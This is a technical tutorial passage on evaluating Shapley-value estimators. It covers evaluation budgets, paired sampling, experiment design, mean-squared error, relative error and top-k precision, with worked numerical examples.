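When game values are stored, the time per evaluation $c$ is close to zero, so the measured runtime is almost entirely the method's own computation time $t$. One can record $t$ and compute the total time $T$ for any $c$. Suppose two methods each use 10,000 evaluations and need 1 and 60 seconds for their own computations. At one millisecond per evaluation, the totals are 11 and 70 seconds. At one second per evaluation, they are 10,001 and 10,060 seconds, a difference of 0.6%.

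Counting the evaluations actually made is useful whichever accuracy measure is plotted. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) compares methods by running time, in games where every evaluation trains a new model. Its proposed method has a nominal sample size of five times the number of features, or 75 for a dataset with 15 features. The paper notes that the true count can differ because the method also enumerates small groups of coalitions and reuses cached values. With one of the models tested, the method took 14.7 seconds, while the exact calculation, with 32,768 coalitions, took 11.5 minutes. If each evaluation took about as long in both, the method made roughly 700 evaluations, nine times its nominal sample size.

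### Choosing the budgets

In the PolySHAP experiments, the budgets run from $d+1$ to $\min(2^d, 20{,}000)$. The lower end is a natural minimum for two of the main methods, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling needs $d+1$ coalitions to complete one order, because it starts from the empty coalition and adds the $d$ features one by one. KernelSHAP has $d$ coefficients, but the required sum fixes one of them, so it needs at least $d-1$ coalitions plus the empty and full ones, which also makes $d+1$.

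The largest budget is enough to evaluate every coalition for up to 14 features. With more features, the budget is capped at 20,000 evaluations, which cover 31% of all coalitions with 16 features but only 0.002% with 30.

Budgets that grow by a constant factor suit these ranges better than evenly spaced ones, because errors often fall by a similar factor each time the budget doubles. With 14 features, doubling from 16 to 16,384 gives eleven budgets. Even numbers are convenient for paired sampling, since each pair uses two evaluations and the empty and full coalitions take two more. Budgets proportional to $d$ also help when comparing games of different sizes. The main results table for OddSHAP, for example, uses about 100 evaluations per feature.

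Some methods can't use the smallest budgets. A polynomial regression has a unique solution only if it has at least as many suitable coalition values as free coefficients, and the number of coefficients rises quickly:

| Interactions included | $d=14$ | $d=30$ | $d=60$ | $d=101$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (KernelSHAP) | 14 | 30 | 60 | 101 |
| Pairs | 105 | 465 | 1,830 | 5,151 |
| Pairs and triples | 469 | 4,525 | 36,050 | 171,801 |

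This is why Pelegrina and colleagues' curves start later for models with higher-order interactions. With a cap of 20,000 evaluations, a polynomial with all triples has no curve for 60 or more features.

A method that needs a large minimum budget can also be very inaccurate just above that minimum. On NHANES, a health-survey game with 79 features, a regression that includes all pairs of features has 3,160 coefficients. With 3,174 evaluations and no paired sampling, its mean-squared error was 0.24, twenty times that of KernelSHAP. With barely more evaluations than coefficients, the regression overfits the sample. Missing results also distort average ranks across games, so it is best to compare methods only at budgets where all of them have results, and to report each method's minimum budget separately.

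A single curve can combine results from two methods. The published version of OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of its tree proxy when the budget is below ten evaluations per feature, so with 101 features its curve shows the proxy's values up to about 1,000 evaluations. The version in *shapiq* never switches to another estimator and raises an error if the budget is below its minimum. Results labelled OddSHAP can therefore differ at small budgets depending on the version used.

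The right-hand end of a curve is also uninformative, because KernelSHAP, PolySHAP and other consistent methods return the exact values once they have every coalition. If coalitions are sampled without replacement, the errors of these methods all fall to zero as the budget approaches $2^d$. Anyone who can evaluate 250 of the 256 coalitions of an 8-feature game can evaluate the other six and needs no estimator. Budgets this large are useful for finding programming errors, but conclusions about practical use should rest on budgets that cover a small share of the coalitions.

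### Options that should match

Two methods with the same budget may still differ in whether they can sample a coalition more than once. An 8-feature game has 254 coalitions besides the empty and the full one. If we draw 254 times with replacement, choosing the size uniformly and then a coalition of that size uniformly, we expect about 138 different coalitions. The same number of draws without replacement would find all 254. If a program caches values, repeated draws need no new evaluations, so one has to decide whether the budget limits draws or distinct evaluations. The number of distinct evaluations is closer to the amount of computation a user has to run.

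Another option is to evaluate the smallest and largest coalitions exhaustively, since there are few of them and they carry large weights. Pelegrina and colleagues always start with every coalition of size 1, 2, $d-2$ and $d-1$. This takes 210 evaluations with 14 features but 10,302 with 101, more than half of a 20,000 budget. The PolySHAP experiments use a rule that adapts to the budget, enumerating all coalitions of a given size when the expected number of draws at that size exceeds the number of coalitions. With 14 features and 1,600 draws spread evenly over 13 sizes, the expected number is about 123 per size, so the rule enumerates the sizes with 14 and 91 coalitions and samples the others.

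Sampling probabilities also affect the errors. Fumagalli and colleagues drew coalition sizes uniformly for every version of PolySHAP, including the one without interactions, which they call KernelSHAP. Their KernelSHAP is therefore close to LeverageSHAP, and its errors don't apply to an implementation that uses the original sampling weights.

Methods that use a tree proxy also need settings for the proxy. In the OddSHAP experiments, all such methods used the boosted-tree library LightGBM with the same settings, including 100 trees and a maximum depth of 10. OddSHAP lost accuracy when the depth was below 5 and gained little from larger trees. In the PolySHAP experiments, RegressionMSR used XGBoost instead, so its results in the two studies come from different versions of the estimator.

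Tuning one method's proxy while leaving another's at its defaults would give the first method an advantage unrelated to its design. Choosing settings by their error against the exact Shapley values of the test games gives a method information no user would have. One can instead tune on separate games or, without any new evaluations, by cross-validation on the coalitions already sampled.

### Paired sampling

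Paired sampling has the best-documented effect of these options. On the 8-feature Housing game, at the same budget, it reduced KernelSHAP's average mean-squared error from $4.2\times10^{-5}$ to $5.5\times10^{-6}$, a factor of nearly eight. The next table, with results from Fumagalli and colleagues, adds a polynomial regression with all pairs of features.

| Game | $d$ | KernelSHAP, unpaired | Regression with pairs, unpaired | Either method, paired |
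|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 8 | $4.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Bike | 12 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| DistilBERT | 14 | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| Estate | 15 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.012 | 0.24 | 0.0026 |

The last column needs only one number per game because the two methods give identical estimates with paired samples, as shown in the previous section. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, had already proved this for games with no interactions among more than two players.

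Fumagalli and colleagues explain the result in the OddSHAP paper by splitting the game into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

Replacing a coalition with its complement changes the sign of the odd part but leaves the even part unchanged. As we saw earlier, the even part cancels out of the Shapley values. In the three-feature example from the first section, $v(\{1\}) = 14$ and $v(\{2,3\}) = 12$, so the odd part of {1} is 1 and the even part is 13. If we add 100 to both game values, the even part rises to 113 and the Shapley values remain 6, 1 and 2. In an unpaired sample that contains {1} but not {2,3}, the extra 100 would wrongly raise the estimate for feature 1.

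Paired sampling prevents this mistake. For a coalition $S$, let $a$ be the regression's error on the odd part and $b$ its error on the even part. For the complement, $a$ changes sign and $b$ does not. The regression gives both coalitions the same weight, so the squared errors of the pair add up to

$$(a+b)^2 + (-a+b)^2 = 2a^2 + 2b^2.$$

The cross terms cancel when each coalition is sampled with its complement, so the regression fits the odd part independently of the even part. Without the complement, the term $2ab$ remains, and errors on the even part distort the Shapley estimates.

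The same split explains why adding pairs of features does not change the Shapley-value estimates. If a present feature is coded as −1 and an absent one as +1, moving to the complement flips every sign, so a single feature or a product of three changes sign, but a product of two does not. Pairs therefore enlarge only the even part of the regression. By the same argument, paired regressions with interactions up to order three and up to order four give the same estimates. The PolySHAP paper conjectured this pattern from experiments, and the OddSHAP paper proves it for every odd order.

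One drawback of pairing is that $m$ evaluations provide only $m/2$ independent draws. In the table, the regression with pairs has about half as much error without pairing as with it on DistilBERT and Estate. The effect also varies between estimators. On Housing, pairing reduces the error of permutation sampling by a factor of seven and that of RegressionMSR by a factor of two. On NHANES, however, it raises RegressionMSR's error slightly, from $4.5\times10^{-4}$ to $5.3\times10^{-4}$.

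*Adalina* (2026) shows that, for a family of estimators that average weighted coalition values, pairing each coalition with its complement reduces the mean-squared error if and only if the product of their two values, after the estimator's adjustments, is positive on average. This comparison counts each pair as two evaluations. The two values enter the estimate with opposite signs, so their errors tend to cancel if the values are similar and add up if they are opposite.

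Comparing a paired method with an unpaired one largely measures the effect of pairing, as the Housing results show. When neither method uses pairing, the regression with pairs has less than half of KernelSHAP's error. When only KernelSHAP uses it, KernelSHAP appears three and a half times as accurate as the regression with pairs. When both use it, the two are identical.

Using only paired or only unpaired sampling for every method isn't always fair, because the unpaired regression does better on some games and OddSHAP is designed for paired samples. Where a method allows both settings, the clearest solution is to run both and compare methods within each setting. A further comparison can use each method's better setting, chosen on games outside that comparison.

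### The experimental loop

The experiment consists of five nested loops:

```
for game in games:
    for instance in instances[game]:
        v, exact = load(game, instance)
        for budget in budgets[game]:
            for method in methods:
                for seed in seeds:
                    counted_v = limit_and_count(v, budget)
                    estimate = method(counted_v, budget, seed)
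                    save(estimate, settings, counts, time)
```

Each method accesses the game through a wrapper that counts distinct evaluations and blocks requests beyond the budget. Methods have no access to the exact values, which are used only for scoring. The loop treats each variant with different pairing or proxy settings as a separate method.

For every run, it is best to store:

- the full vector of $d$ estimates;
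- identifiers for the game, instance, method, budget and seed;
- the number of distinct evaluations used, and the estimator's own computing time;
- the sampling options, proxy settings and software version;
- any error message or change of method at small budgets.

The exact values and the game's background rows need to be stored only once per instance. Storing the estimates as well as their errors makes it possible to compute another metric later without repeating the experiment. Fifteen games with 30 instances each, ten budgets, eight methods and ten seeds make 360,000 runs. With an average of 31 features, the estimates from these runs occupy only about 90 megabytes.

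Methods that accept any set of coalitions can share the same sample in each run, so that chance affects them equally. Pelegrina and colleagues point out that one stream of sampled coalitions is enough to fit models of several orders. Giving other methods the same seed doesn't guarantee that they sample the same coalitions, because each program may use random numbers differently.

Seeds and library versions should be recorded because defaults change. According to the release notes of *shapiq*, the library by Muschalik and colleagues, the tree-proxy estimator ProxySHAP used a fixed seed when the user gave none, from version 1.5.2 in June 2026 until version 1.7.0 in August. During that period, a user who ran it ten times on the same game without setting a seed would have obtained identical estimates and might have concluded that the estimator was perfectly stable. Version 1.7.0 also changed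 the default sampling weights of RegressionMSR.

Repeated runs show how much an estimate depends on the random draw, and additional instances show how much accuracy varies between predictions. Pelegrina and colleagues averaged 50 runs for most of their games and 10 for the local explanation games. The PolySHAP and OddSHAP experiments used 30 instances per game. If computing time is limited, a few runs on each of many instances are usually more informative than many runs on a few, because the standard error across instances is calculated from one average per instance. A deterministic method needs only one run per instance and budget.

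## Mean-squared error

For one run on one instance, the mean-squared error (MSE) of the estimated Shapley values is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i\bigr)^2.$$

In the three-feature game from the first section, the exact Shapley values are 6, 1 and 2. Permutation sampling with the orders (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) gives estimates of 5.5, 2 and 1.5. The errors are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the MSE is (0.25 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5.

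### Averaging over runs and instances

Another random seed would select other orders and produce a different MSE. This game is small enough to list every outcome. If each run uses a single order, six runs are equally likely:

| Order | Estimate for feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | −1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
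| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The expected MSE is the average of the last column, which is 4, although no single run has an MSE of 4. In larger games, one estimates this expectation by averaging the MSE of $R$ runs on the same instance. A benchmark then averages the results over its $N$ instances:

$$\overline{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\text{MSE}_{n,r}.$$

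Papers use the name MSE at all of these levels. In the paper that introduced SVARM, Kolpaczki and colleagues define it as the expected squared error of a single feature's estimate, and they average it over all features and 100 repetitions in their experiments. The PolySHAP errors in the earlier sections are averages over 30 instances, and a few difficult instances can dominate such a mean.

We should compute the MSE of each run separately, then average the MSEs. If we instead averaged the estimates of ten single-order runs and scored the result, the expected MSE would be 0.4 rather than 4, which is the error of an estimator with ten times the budget.

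### Bias and variance

An estimator can be wrong because its estimates scatter from run to run or because they centre on the wrong value. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of $\hat\phi_i$ over all possible runs. Writing the error as $(\hat\phi_i - \mu_i) + (\mu_i - \phi_i)$ and squaring it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i-\mu_i)^2\bigr] + 2(\mu_i-\phi_i)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi_i-\mu_i\bigr] + (\mu_i-\phi_i)^2.$$

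The middle term is zero by the definition of $\mu_i$. The first term is the variance and the last is the squared bias, so the expected MSE is the variance plus the squared bias, averaged over features. For unbiased estimators such as SVARM and permutation sampling, the expected MSE is the average variance.

We can estimate the variance and the squared bias separately by running the estimator several times on one instance. Suppose a feature's exact value is 0.30, and ten runs have a mean of 0.34 and a sample standard deviation of 0.05. The estimated variance is 0.0025. The squared distance of the mean from the exact value is 0.0016, but part of this is due to chance, because the mean of ten runs has a variance of about 0.0025/10 = 0.00025. Subtracting that leaves an estimated squared bias of 0.00135. The two estimates add up to 0.00385, which equals the average squared error of the ten runs.

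The split between bias and variance matters to anyone who can run the estimator more times. Averaging more runs reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias, so in this example the squared error would never fall much below 0.00135.

Removing the bias doesn't always reduce the MSE. Witter and colleagues tested this with cross-fitting, which makes RegressionMSR unbiased. They split the sampled coalitions into ten parts, train ten proxies on nine parts each, correct each proxy on the part left out of its training, and average the results. With a linear proxy, the cross-fitted version differs from LeverageSHAP only in the cross-fitting, and it had 17% more error than LeverageSHAP on average over eight datasets. With boosted trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and weighting scheme (Shapley values are one such scheme), and the error without it was typically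 1.8 times as large. Trees fit their training samples closely, so the residuals on those samples are too small to correct the proxy fully. However, the version without cross-fitting was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

The MSR correction reduces a proxy's bias but adds variance. Thies and colleagues derived a bound on this added variance. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of features for Shapley values, but linearly for interactions between pairs and quadratically for interactions among triples. This helps explain why the correction works better for Shapley values than for interactions.

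### The expected error of independent sampling

For simple sampling methods, a short formula predicts the expected MSE. Suppose an estimator works in $M$ independent rounds. In each round it draws one marginal contribution for every feature, with the probabilities of the Shapley formula, and at the end it averages them. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of feature $i$'s marginal contribution in one round. The average of $M$ independent draws has variance $\sigma_i^2/M$ and no bias, so averaging over the features gives

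$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MSE}] = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2.$$

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that the formula holds however strongly the features' contributions within a round depend on each other. MSE adds up each feature's squared error and contains no products of two features' errors. In permutation sampling, for example, the contributions in one order always sum to the same total, but this dependence does not affect the expected MSE.

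The table of six orders gives the variances for the three-feature game. Feature 1 contributes 4, 4, 4, 7, 10 and 7, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 5. Features 2 and 3 have variances of 2 and 5. The three variances sum to 12, so the expected MSE is $12/(3M) = 4/M$, which is 4 for one order, as before, and 0.04 for a hundred.

Two independent orders have an expected MSE of 2, but the run with the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 had an MSE of 0.5. These orders are not independent, because the second is the reverse of the first. In this game, all three pairs of an order and its reverse have an MSE of exactly 0.5. The formula still applies if we treat each pair as one round and use the variance of the pair's average.

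To compare sampling schemes at the same budget, we need the number of evaluations per round. The simplest scheme draws a separate coalition for each feature and evaluates it with and without that feature. CMCS, which Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier introduced in the same paper, draws one coalition for all features and records how the game value changes when each feature leaves or joins it. Permutation sampling can reuse the values of the empty and the full coalition in every order.

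| Scheme | Evaluations per round | Expected MSE at budget $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coalitions | $2d$ | $\dfrac{2}{m}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ |
| One shared coalition (CMCS) | $d+1$ | $\dfrac{d+1}{dm}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ |
| One random order | $d-1$, plus 2 in total | $\dfrac{d-1}{d(m-2)}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ |

The variances are the same in all three rows because each scheme draws a feature's marginal contribution with the same probabilities. Sharing evaluations therefore cuts the expected MSE roughly in half.

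The formula is also a convenient way to test new code. In a game with eight features, for example, one can calculate every $\sigma_i^2$ exactly, run the estimator with a thousand seeds and compare the average MSE with the prediction. A clear difference suggests a programming error or rounds that are not independent.

The expected MSE of these methods is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so a sampling method with four times the MSE of a competitor needs about four times as many evaluations to match it. The typical error scales with the square root of the MSE, so that method's errors are about twice as large as the competitor's. On the Estate game, KernelSHAP's MSE is 116 times that of RegressionMSR, so its typical error is about 11 times as large.

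The expected squared error also limits how often an estimate can be far off. The probability that $\hat\phi_i$ misses the exact value by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most the expected squared error divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If the expected squared error is $10^{-4}$, at most 4% of runs miss by 0.05 or more.

### Why regression methods suit MSE

Let $L(\hat\phi)$ be the squared error of KernelSHAP's linear fit over all coalitions between the empty and the full one, with the weights $w(s)$ from the first section. For any estimates with the correct sum,

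$$L(\hat\phi) - L(\phi) = (d-1)\cdot\text{MSE}.$$

To derive this, let $e_i$ be the error of feature $i$. The exact values minimise $L$ among all values with the correct sum, so the errors increase $L$ by only the weighted sum of the squares $\bigl(\sum_{i\in S} e_i\bigr)^2$. The weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so when we multiply out these squares, every $e_i^2$ has the same coefficient, and so does every product of two different errors. The errors sum to zero, so $\sum_{i\neq j} e_i e_j = -\sum_i e_i^2$. The increase is therefore a multiple of $\sum_i e_i^2$, and working out the coefficients gives a factor of $(d-1)/d$.

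In the three-feature game, $L$ is 5 for the exact values and 6 for the estimates 5.5, 2 and 1.5. The difference of 1 equals 2 × 0.5, which agrees with the identity.

A better fit to the whole game thus always means a lower MSE. In practice, the estimator fits only the sampled coalitions, so it minimises an approximation of $L$. This objective does not take the order of the features into account. Fumagalli and colleagues say this is why adding interactions to the regression improves top-5 precision less clearly than MSE.

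The identity requires estimates with the correct sum, which KernelSHAP and permutation sampling guarantee but MSR and SVARM do not. Spreading the discrepancy equally over the features corrects the sum for any method without further evaluations. This subtracts the average error from every estimate and lowers the MSE by the square of that average. For errors of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, the average is 0.01, and the MSE falls from $3.7\times10^{-4}$ to $2.7\times10^{-4}$. Since the correction never increases the MSE, a comparison should apply it to every method or report results with and without it.

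### Large errors and output units

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. With ten features, an estimator that is wrong by 0.05 and −0.05 on two of them and exact on the rest has an MSE of 0.0005. A second estimator that is wrong by 0.01 on five features and −0.01 on the other five has an MSE of 0.0001, one fifth of the first, although the absolute errors add up to 0.10 in both cases. This weighting is sensible if one badly wrong attribution would mislead a reader more than several slightly wrong ones.

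MSE also depends on the units of the model's output. If we double the output in the three-feature game, the exact values become 12, 2 and 4, and the estimates from the same two orders become 11, 4 and 3. The errors double to −1, 2 and −1, and the MSE rises from 0.5 to 2. For any estimator whose estimates scale with the output, multiplying the output by $c$ multiplies the MSE by $c^2$.

Suppose a model predicts house prices in units of 100,000 dollars and the MSE of its attributions is $5.5\times10^{-6}$. If the model reported the same prices in dollars, the MSE would be 55,000. The square root is easier to interpret because it is the same amount in either case, 0.00235 units or 235 dollars. Switching a classifier's output from probabilities to log-odds, however, is not a linear conversion, so it creates a new game with different Shapley values.

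Raw MSE values from different games are not comparable. In Fumagalli and colleagues' results with paired sampling, they range from $1.9\times10^{-9}$, for PolySHAP with triples on Adult, to 0.74, for permutation sampling on Bike. Most of this range comes from differences between the games, not the estimators. KernelSHAP's MSE is $1.2\times10^{-7}$ on Adult and 0.57 on Crime, nearly five million times as much. Adult explains a classifier of incomes, while Bike explains predicted numbers of rented bicycles, where an error of 0.5 may be negligible. Crime would account for 92% of a plain average of KernelSHAP's MSE over the 14 games in these results.

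### Relative and absolute errors

The usual remedy is to divide by the size of the exact values. Thies and colleagues report the relative MSE,

$$\text{relative MSE} = \frac{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2},$$

to make games with different magnitudes comparable. Witter and colleagues use the same formula under the name relative squared $\ell_2$ error. Multiplying the output by $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c^2$, so the ratio stays the same.

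Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\bigr|.$$

The next table compares the measures for the estimates 5.5, 2 and 1.5.

| Measure | Value in the example | If the output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.50 | four times as large |
| Square root of MSE | 0.71 | twice as large |
| MAE | 0.67 | twice as large |
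| Relative MSE | 0.037 | unchanged |

MAE has the same units as the output, so it is easy to read, but it is no more comparable across games than the square root of the MSE. It gives large errors less weight than the MSE does. In the ten-feature example, both estimators have an MAE of 0.01. If the second one's errors grew from 0.01 to 0.015, its MAE would rise to 0.015, above the first one's, but its MSE would still be less than half the first one's. The square root of the MSE equals the MAE when all errors have the same size and exceeds it by more when a few features account for most of the error, so reporting both shows how concentrated the errors are.

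Two simple baselines help interpret relative MSE. An estimator that returns zero for every feature scores exactly 1. A better baseline splits $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ equally among the features, which takes only two evaluations. The equal split uses no information about individual features, so a useful estimator should have a lower error. In the three-feature game, it assigns 3 to each feature and has a relative MSE of 14/41, or 0.34. Permutation sampling's 0.037 is about a ninth of that.

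Some games are harder than others even when the error is measured without units. With 40 evaluations per feature, Witter and colleagues measured a relative MSE for LeverageSHAP of $1.3\times10^{-8}$ on a real-estate dataset and $1.9\times10^{-3}$ on a bike-sharing dataset, a ratio of about 150,000. The square roots of these values correspond to errors of about 0.01% and 4% of the size of the exact values. An average of relative errors over games therefore still depends mainly on the hardest ones, which is one reason some comparisons use average ranks instead.

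### When all exact values are near zero

Relative MSE becomes unstable if every exact value of an instance is close to zero, because the denominator is then close to zero too. A prediction close to the average is not enough to cause this, since positive and negative values can cancel. For example, 0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero, but their squares, which the denominator uses, add up to 0.18.

All Shapley values can be exactly zero in a fixed-baseline game for a single decision tree. If the instance and the baseline reach the same leaf, every mixture of the two also reaches it, so the game is constant. The relative MSE is then 0/0 for a perfect estimate and infinite for any other.

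A single instance with small but nonzero exact values can distort the average relative MSE across a benchmark. Suppose there are 30 instances with ten features each. In 29 of them, every exact value is 0.1 and the relative MSE is 0.001, so the MSE is $10^{-5}$. In the last one, every exact value is 0.0001 and every error is 0.001 in size. Its MSE is only $10^{-6}$, lower than in the other instances, but its relative MSE is 100. The average relative MSE is then 3.3, which makes the estimator look worse than returning zeros.

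One solution is to add up the errors and the exact values over all instances of a game before dividing:

$$\text{pooled relative MSE} = \frac{\sum_n\sum_i(\hat\phi_{n,i}-\phi_{n,i})^2}{\sum_n\sum_i\phi_{n,i}^2}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.001. Every instance of a game has the same denominator, so the ratio between two methods is the same as for raw MSE. Averaging the relative errors of each instance can reverse the order of two methods, because it gives more weight to instances with small Shapley values. That weighting is reasonable if the relative sizes of the attributions matter equally for every instance, but it needs a rule for instances with Shapley values near zero, such as a minimum denominator fixed before the experiment. Dropping these instances would leave out some predictions that users may want to explain.

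### Errors hidden by the number of features

Dividing by $d$ can make a poor explanation look accurate if most features hardly matter. Suppose four features have exact values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an estimator returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Every value is wrong by 0.1, and the estimator ranks the most important feature second. If there are also 96 features that the model ignores, and the estimator correctly assigns zero to each of them, the mean-squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.0004, even though the estimates for the first four features are the same.

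| | 4 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MSE | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| MAE | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Relative MSE | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The MSE and the MAE fall by a factor of 25, although the explanation of the four relevant features is no more accurate than before. Relative MSE stays the same because $d$ cancels out of the ratio.

The same effect appears in the formula for independent sampling. A feature that never changes the game has $\sigma_i^2 = 0$, so adding such features increases $d$ but not the sum of the variances. With 100 random orders, the expected MSE in the three-feature game is 0.04. Adding 97 irrelevant features lowers it to 0.0012, while the expected errors on the original three features do not change. The 100 orders now take far more evaluations, so a comparison with a fixed number of evaluations per feature would show a large drop in MSE without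 any improvement in accuracy on the original features.

For the same reason, a low MSE on a large game doesn't show how large the largest error is. RegressionMSR has an average MSE of $5.3\times10^{-4}$ on NHANES, which has 79 features. An instance with this MSE could have errors of 0.023 on every feature or, at the other extreme, an error of about 0.2 on one feature and almost none on the others. If the full vector of estimates is stored, researchers can distinguish these cases by also reporting the largest absolute error, or the MSE over features whose exact values exceed a threshold chosen in advance.

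## Top-k precision

Many explanations list only the few features with the largest Shapley values, such as the five main reasons for refusing a loan. A reader of such a list mainly needs the right features to be on it. Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest exact values and $\hat T_k$ the set of the $k$ features with the largest estimates. Precision@k is the share of the estimated set that belongs to the true one:

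$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|\hat T_k \cap T_k|}{k}.$$

In the three-feature game, the exact values are 6, 1 and 2, so the top two features are 1 and 3. The estimates are 5.5, 2 and 1.5, which makes the estimated top two features 1 and 2. Only feature 1 is in both sets, so precision@2 is 0.5. Precision@1 is 1 because feature 1 comes first in both rankings. Precision@3 is 1 for any estimates because both sets contain every feature.

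Precision is the number of correct selections divided by the number of items selected, and recall is the number of correct selections divided by the number of items that should have been selected. Here both denominators are $k$, so precision and recall are equal. They differ only if the two sets have different sizes, for example when we count how many of the true top five features appear among the ten highest estimates.

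Precision@k depends on nothing but membership. It stays the same if an estimator doubles every value or reverses the order within the top set.

### Signed or absolute values

"Largest" can mean the highest signed values, from the features that raised the prediction most, or the largest absolute values, from the features that changed it most in either direction. The choice can reverse a comparison between two estimators. The next table shows an example for a loan decision with four features and $k = 2$.

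| | Income | Debt | Savings | Age | Signed precision@2 | Absolute precision@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Estimator A | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimator B | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1 |

Estimator A finds the true top two features by signed value, which are income and savings. Only estimator B finds the true top two by absolute value, which are debt and income.

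Ranking features by absolute value suits most displays of "the most important features". The ranking also doesn't depend on which class of a binary classifier we explain. If we explain the probability of refusal instead of approval, every Shapley value changes sign, so the five features with the highest signed values become the five with the lowest. But ranking by absolute value favours features with noisy estimates. If a feature's exact value is 0 and its estimate is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average magnitude of the estimate is 0.08.

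Published studies differ on whether to rank signed or absolute values, and some don't specify. In the paper that introduced CMCS, Kolpaczki and colleagues rank signed values and leave absolute values to future work. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, allow either. Muschalik and colleagues report precision@5 for the *shapiq* benchmarks, and Fumagalli and colleagues report it for PolySHAP, but neither group states which ranking they use.

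The sample output in the *shapiq* documentation, by Muschalik and colleagues, lists "top 10 interactions" that include four negative values, the largest in magnitude being −0.564. This suggests that the library selects by magnitude for display, although its precision metric could follow another rule. To check an installed version, one can compute precision@1 with exact values of −3, 2 and 1 and estimates of 0, 2 and 1. The result is 1 if the metric ranks signed values and 0 if it ranks absolute values.

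The examples below use nonnegative values, for which the two rankings agree.

### The score of random guessing

An estimator that picks $k$ of the $d$ features at random has an expected top-$k$ precision of $k/d$, because each pick belongs to the true top set with probability $k/d$.

Selecting five features at random gives an expected precision@5 of 5/8 = 0.625 on the Housing game, which has 8 features, and 5/101, or about 0.05, on Crime, which has 101. Even the worst possible estimator scores 0.4 on Housing, because only three features lie outside the true top five, so any set of five contains at least two correct ones. In general, the lowest possible precision@k for a game with $d$ features is $\max(0,\,2k-d)/k$.

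A random guess can score well on Housing. Of the 56 possible sets of five features, one scores 1, 15 score 0.8, 30 score 0.6 and 10 score 0.4, so a random guess scores at least 0.8 in 29% of cases. On Crime, 77% of random guesses contain no correct feature.

A chance-corrected score puts random guessing at 0 and a perfect set at 1:

$$\text{corrected precision@}k = \frac{\text{precision@}k - k/d}{1 - k/d}.$$

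This equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, when each rater marks $k$ of the $d$ features. The next table applies the correction to a precision@5 of 0.8.

| Game | $d$ | Lowest score | Random guessing | Corrected value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 8 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| ViT9 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.55 |
| Adult | 14 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.69 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.76 |
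| Crime | 101 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.79 |

The correction never changes the order of the estimators within one game, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. It matters when we compare games. Fumagalli and colleagues found very good precision@5 on tabular games with few features, while image, language and high-dimensional games needed larger budgets for similar results. The chance level can explain part of the contrast between Housing and Crime, but not the one between Housing and ViT9, an image game with only one more feature. Choosing a smaller $k$ also helps in small games because it lowers the chance level, which is only 0.125 for precision@1 on Housing.

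### Ties

The true top-$k$ set is not unique if the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th features have equal exact Shapley values. Such ties occur when features play identical roles, or when fewer than $k$ features affect the prediction and features with a value of zero fill the remaining places.

Kolpaczki and colleagues handle ties with eligible sets. A set of $k$ features is eligible if no other set of $k$ features has a larger sum of exact Shapley values. Precision is the largest number of features that the estimated set shares with any eligible set, divided by $k$.

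Suppose features A to F have exact values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and $k$ is 3. The eligible sets contain A, B and any one of C, D and E, so an estimated set of A, B and D scores 1. A program that accepts only C as the third feature would give the same estimate 0.67, penalising the estimator for choosing D although C and D have equal exact values.

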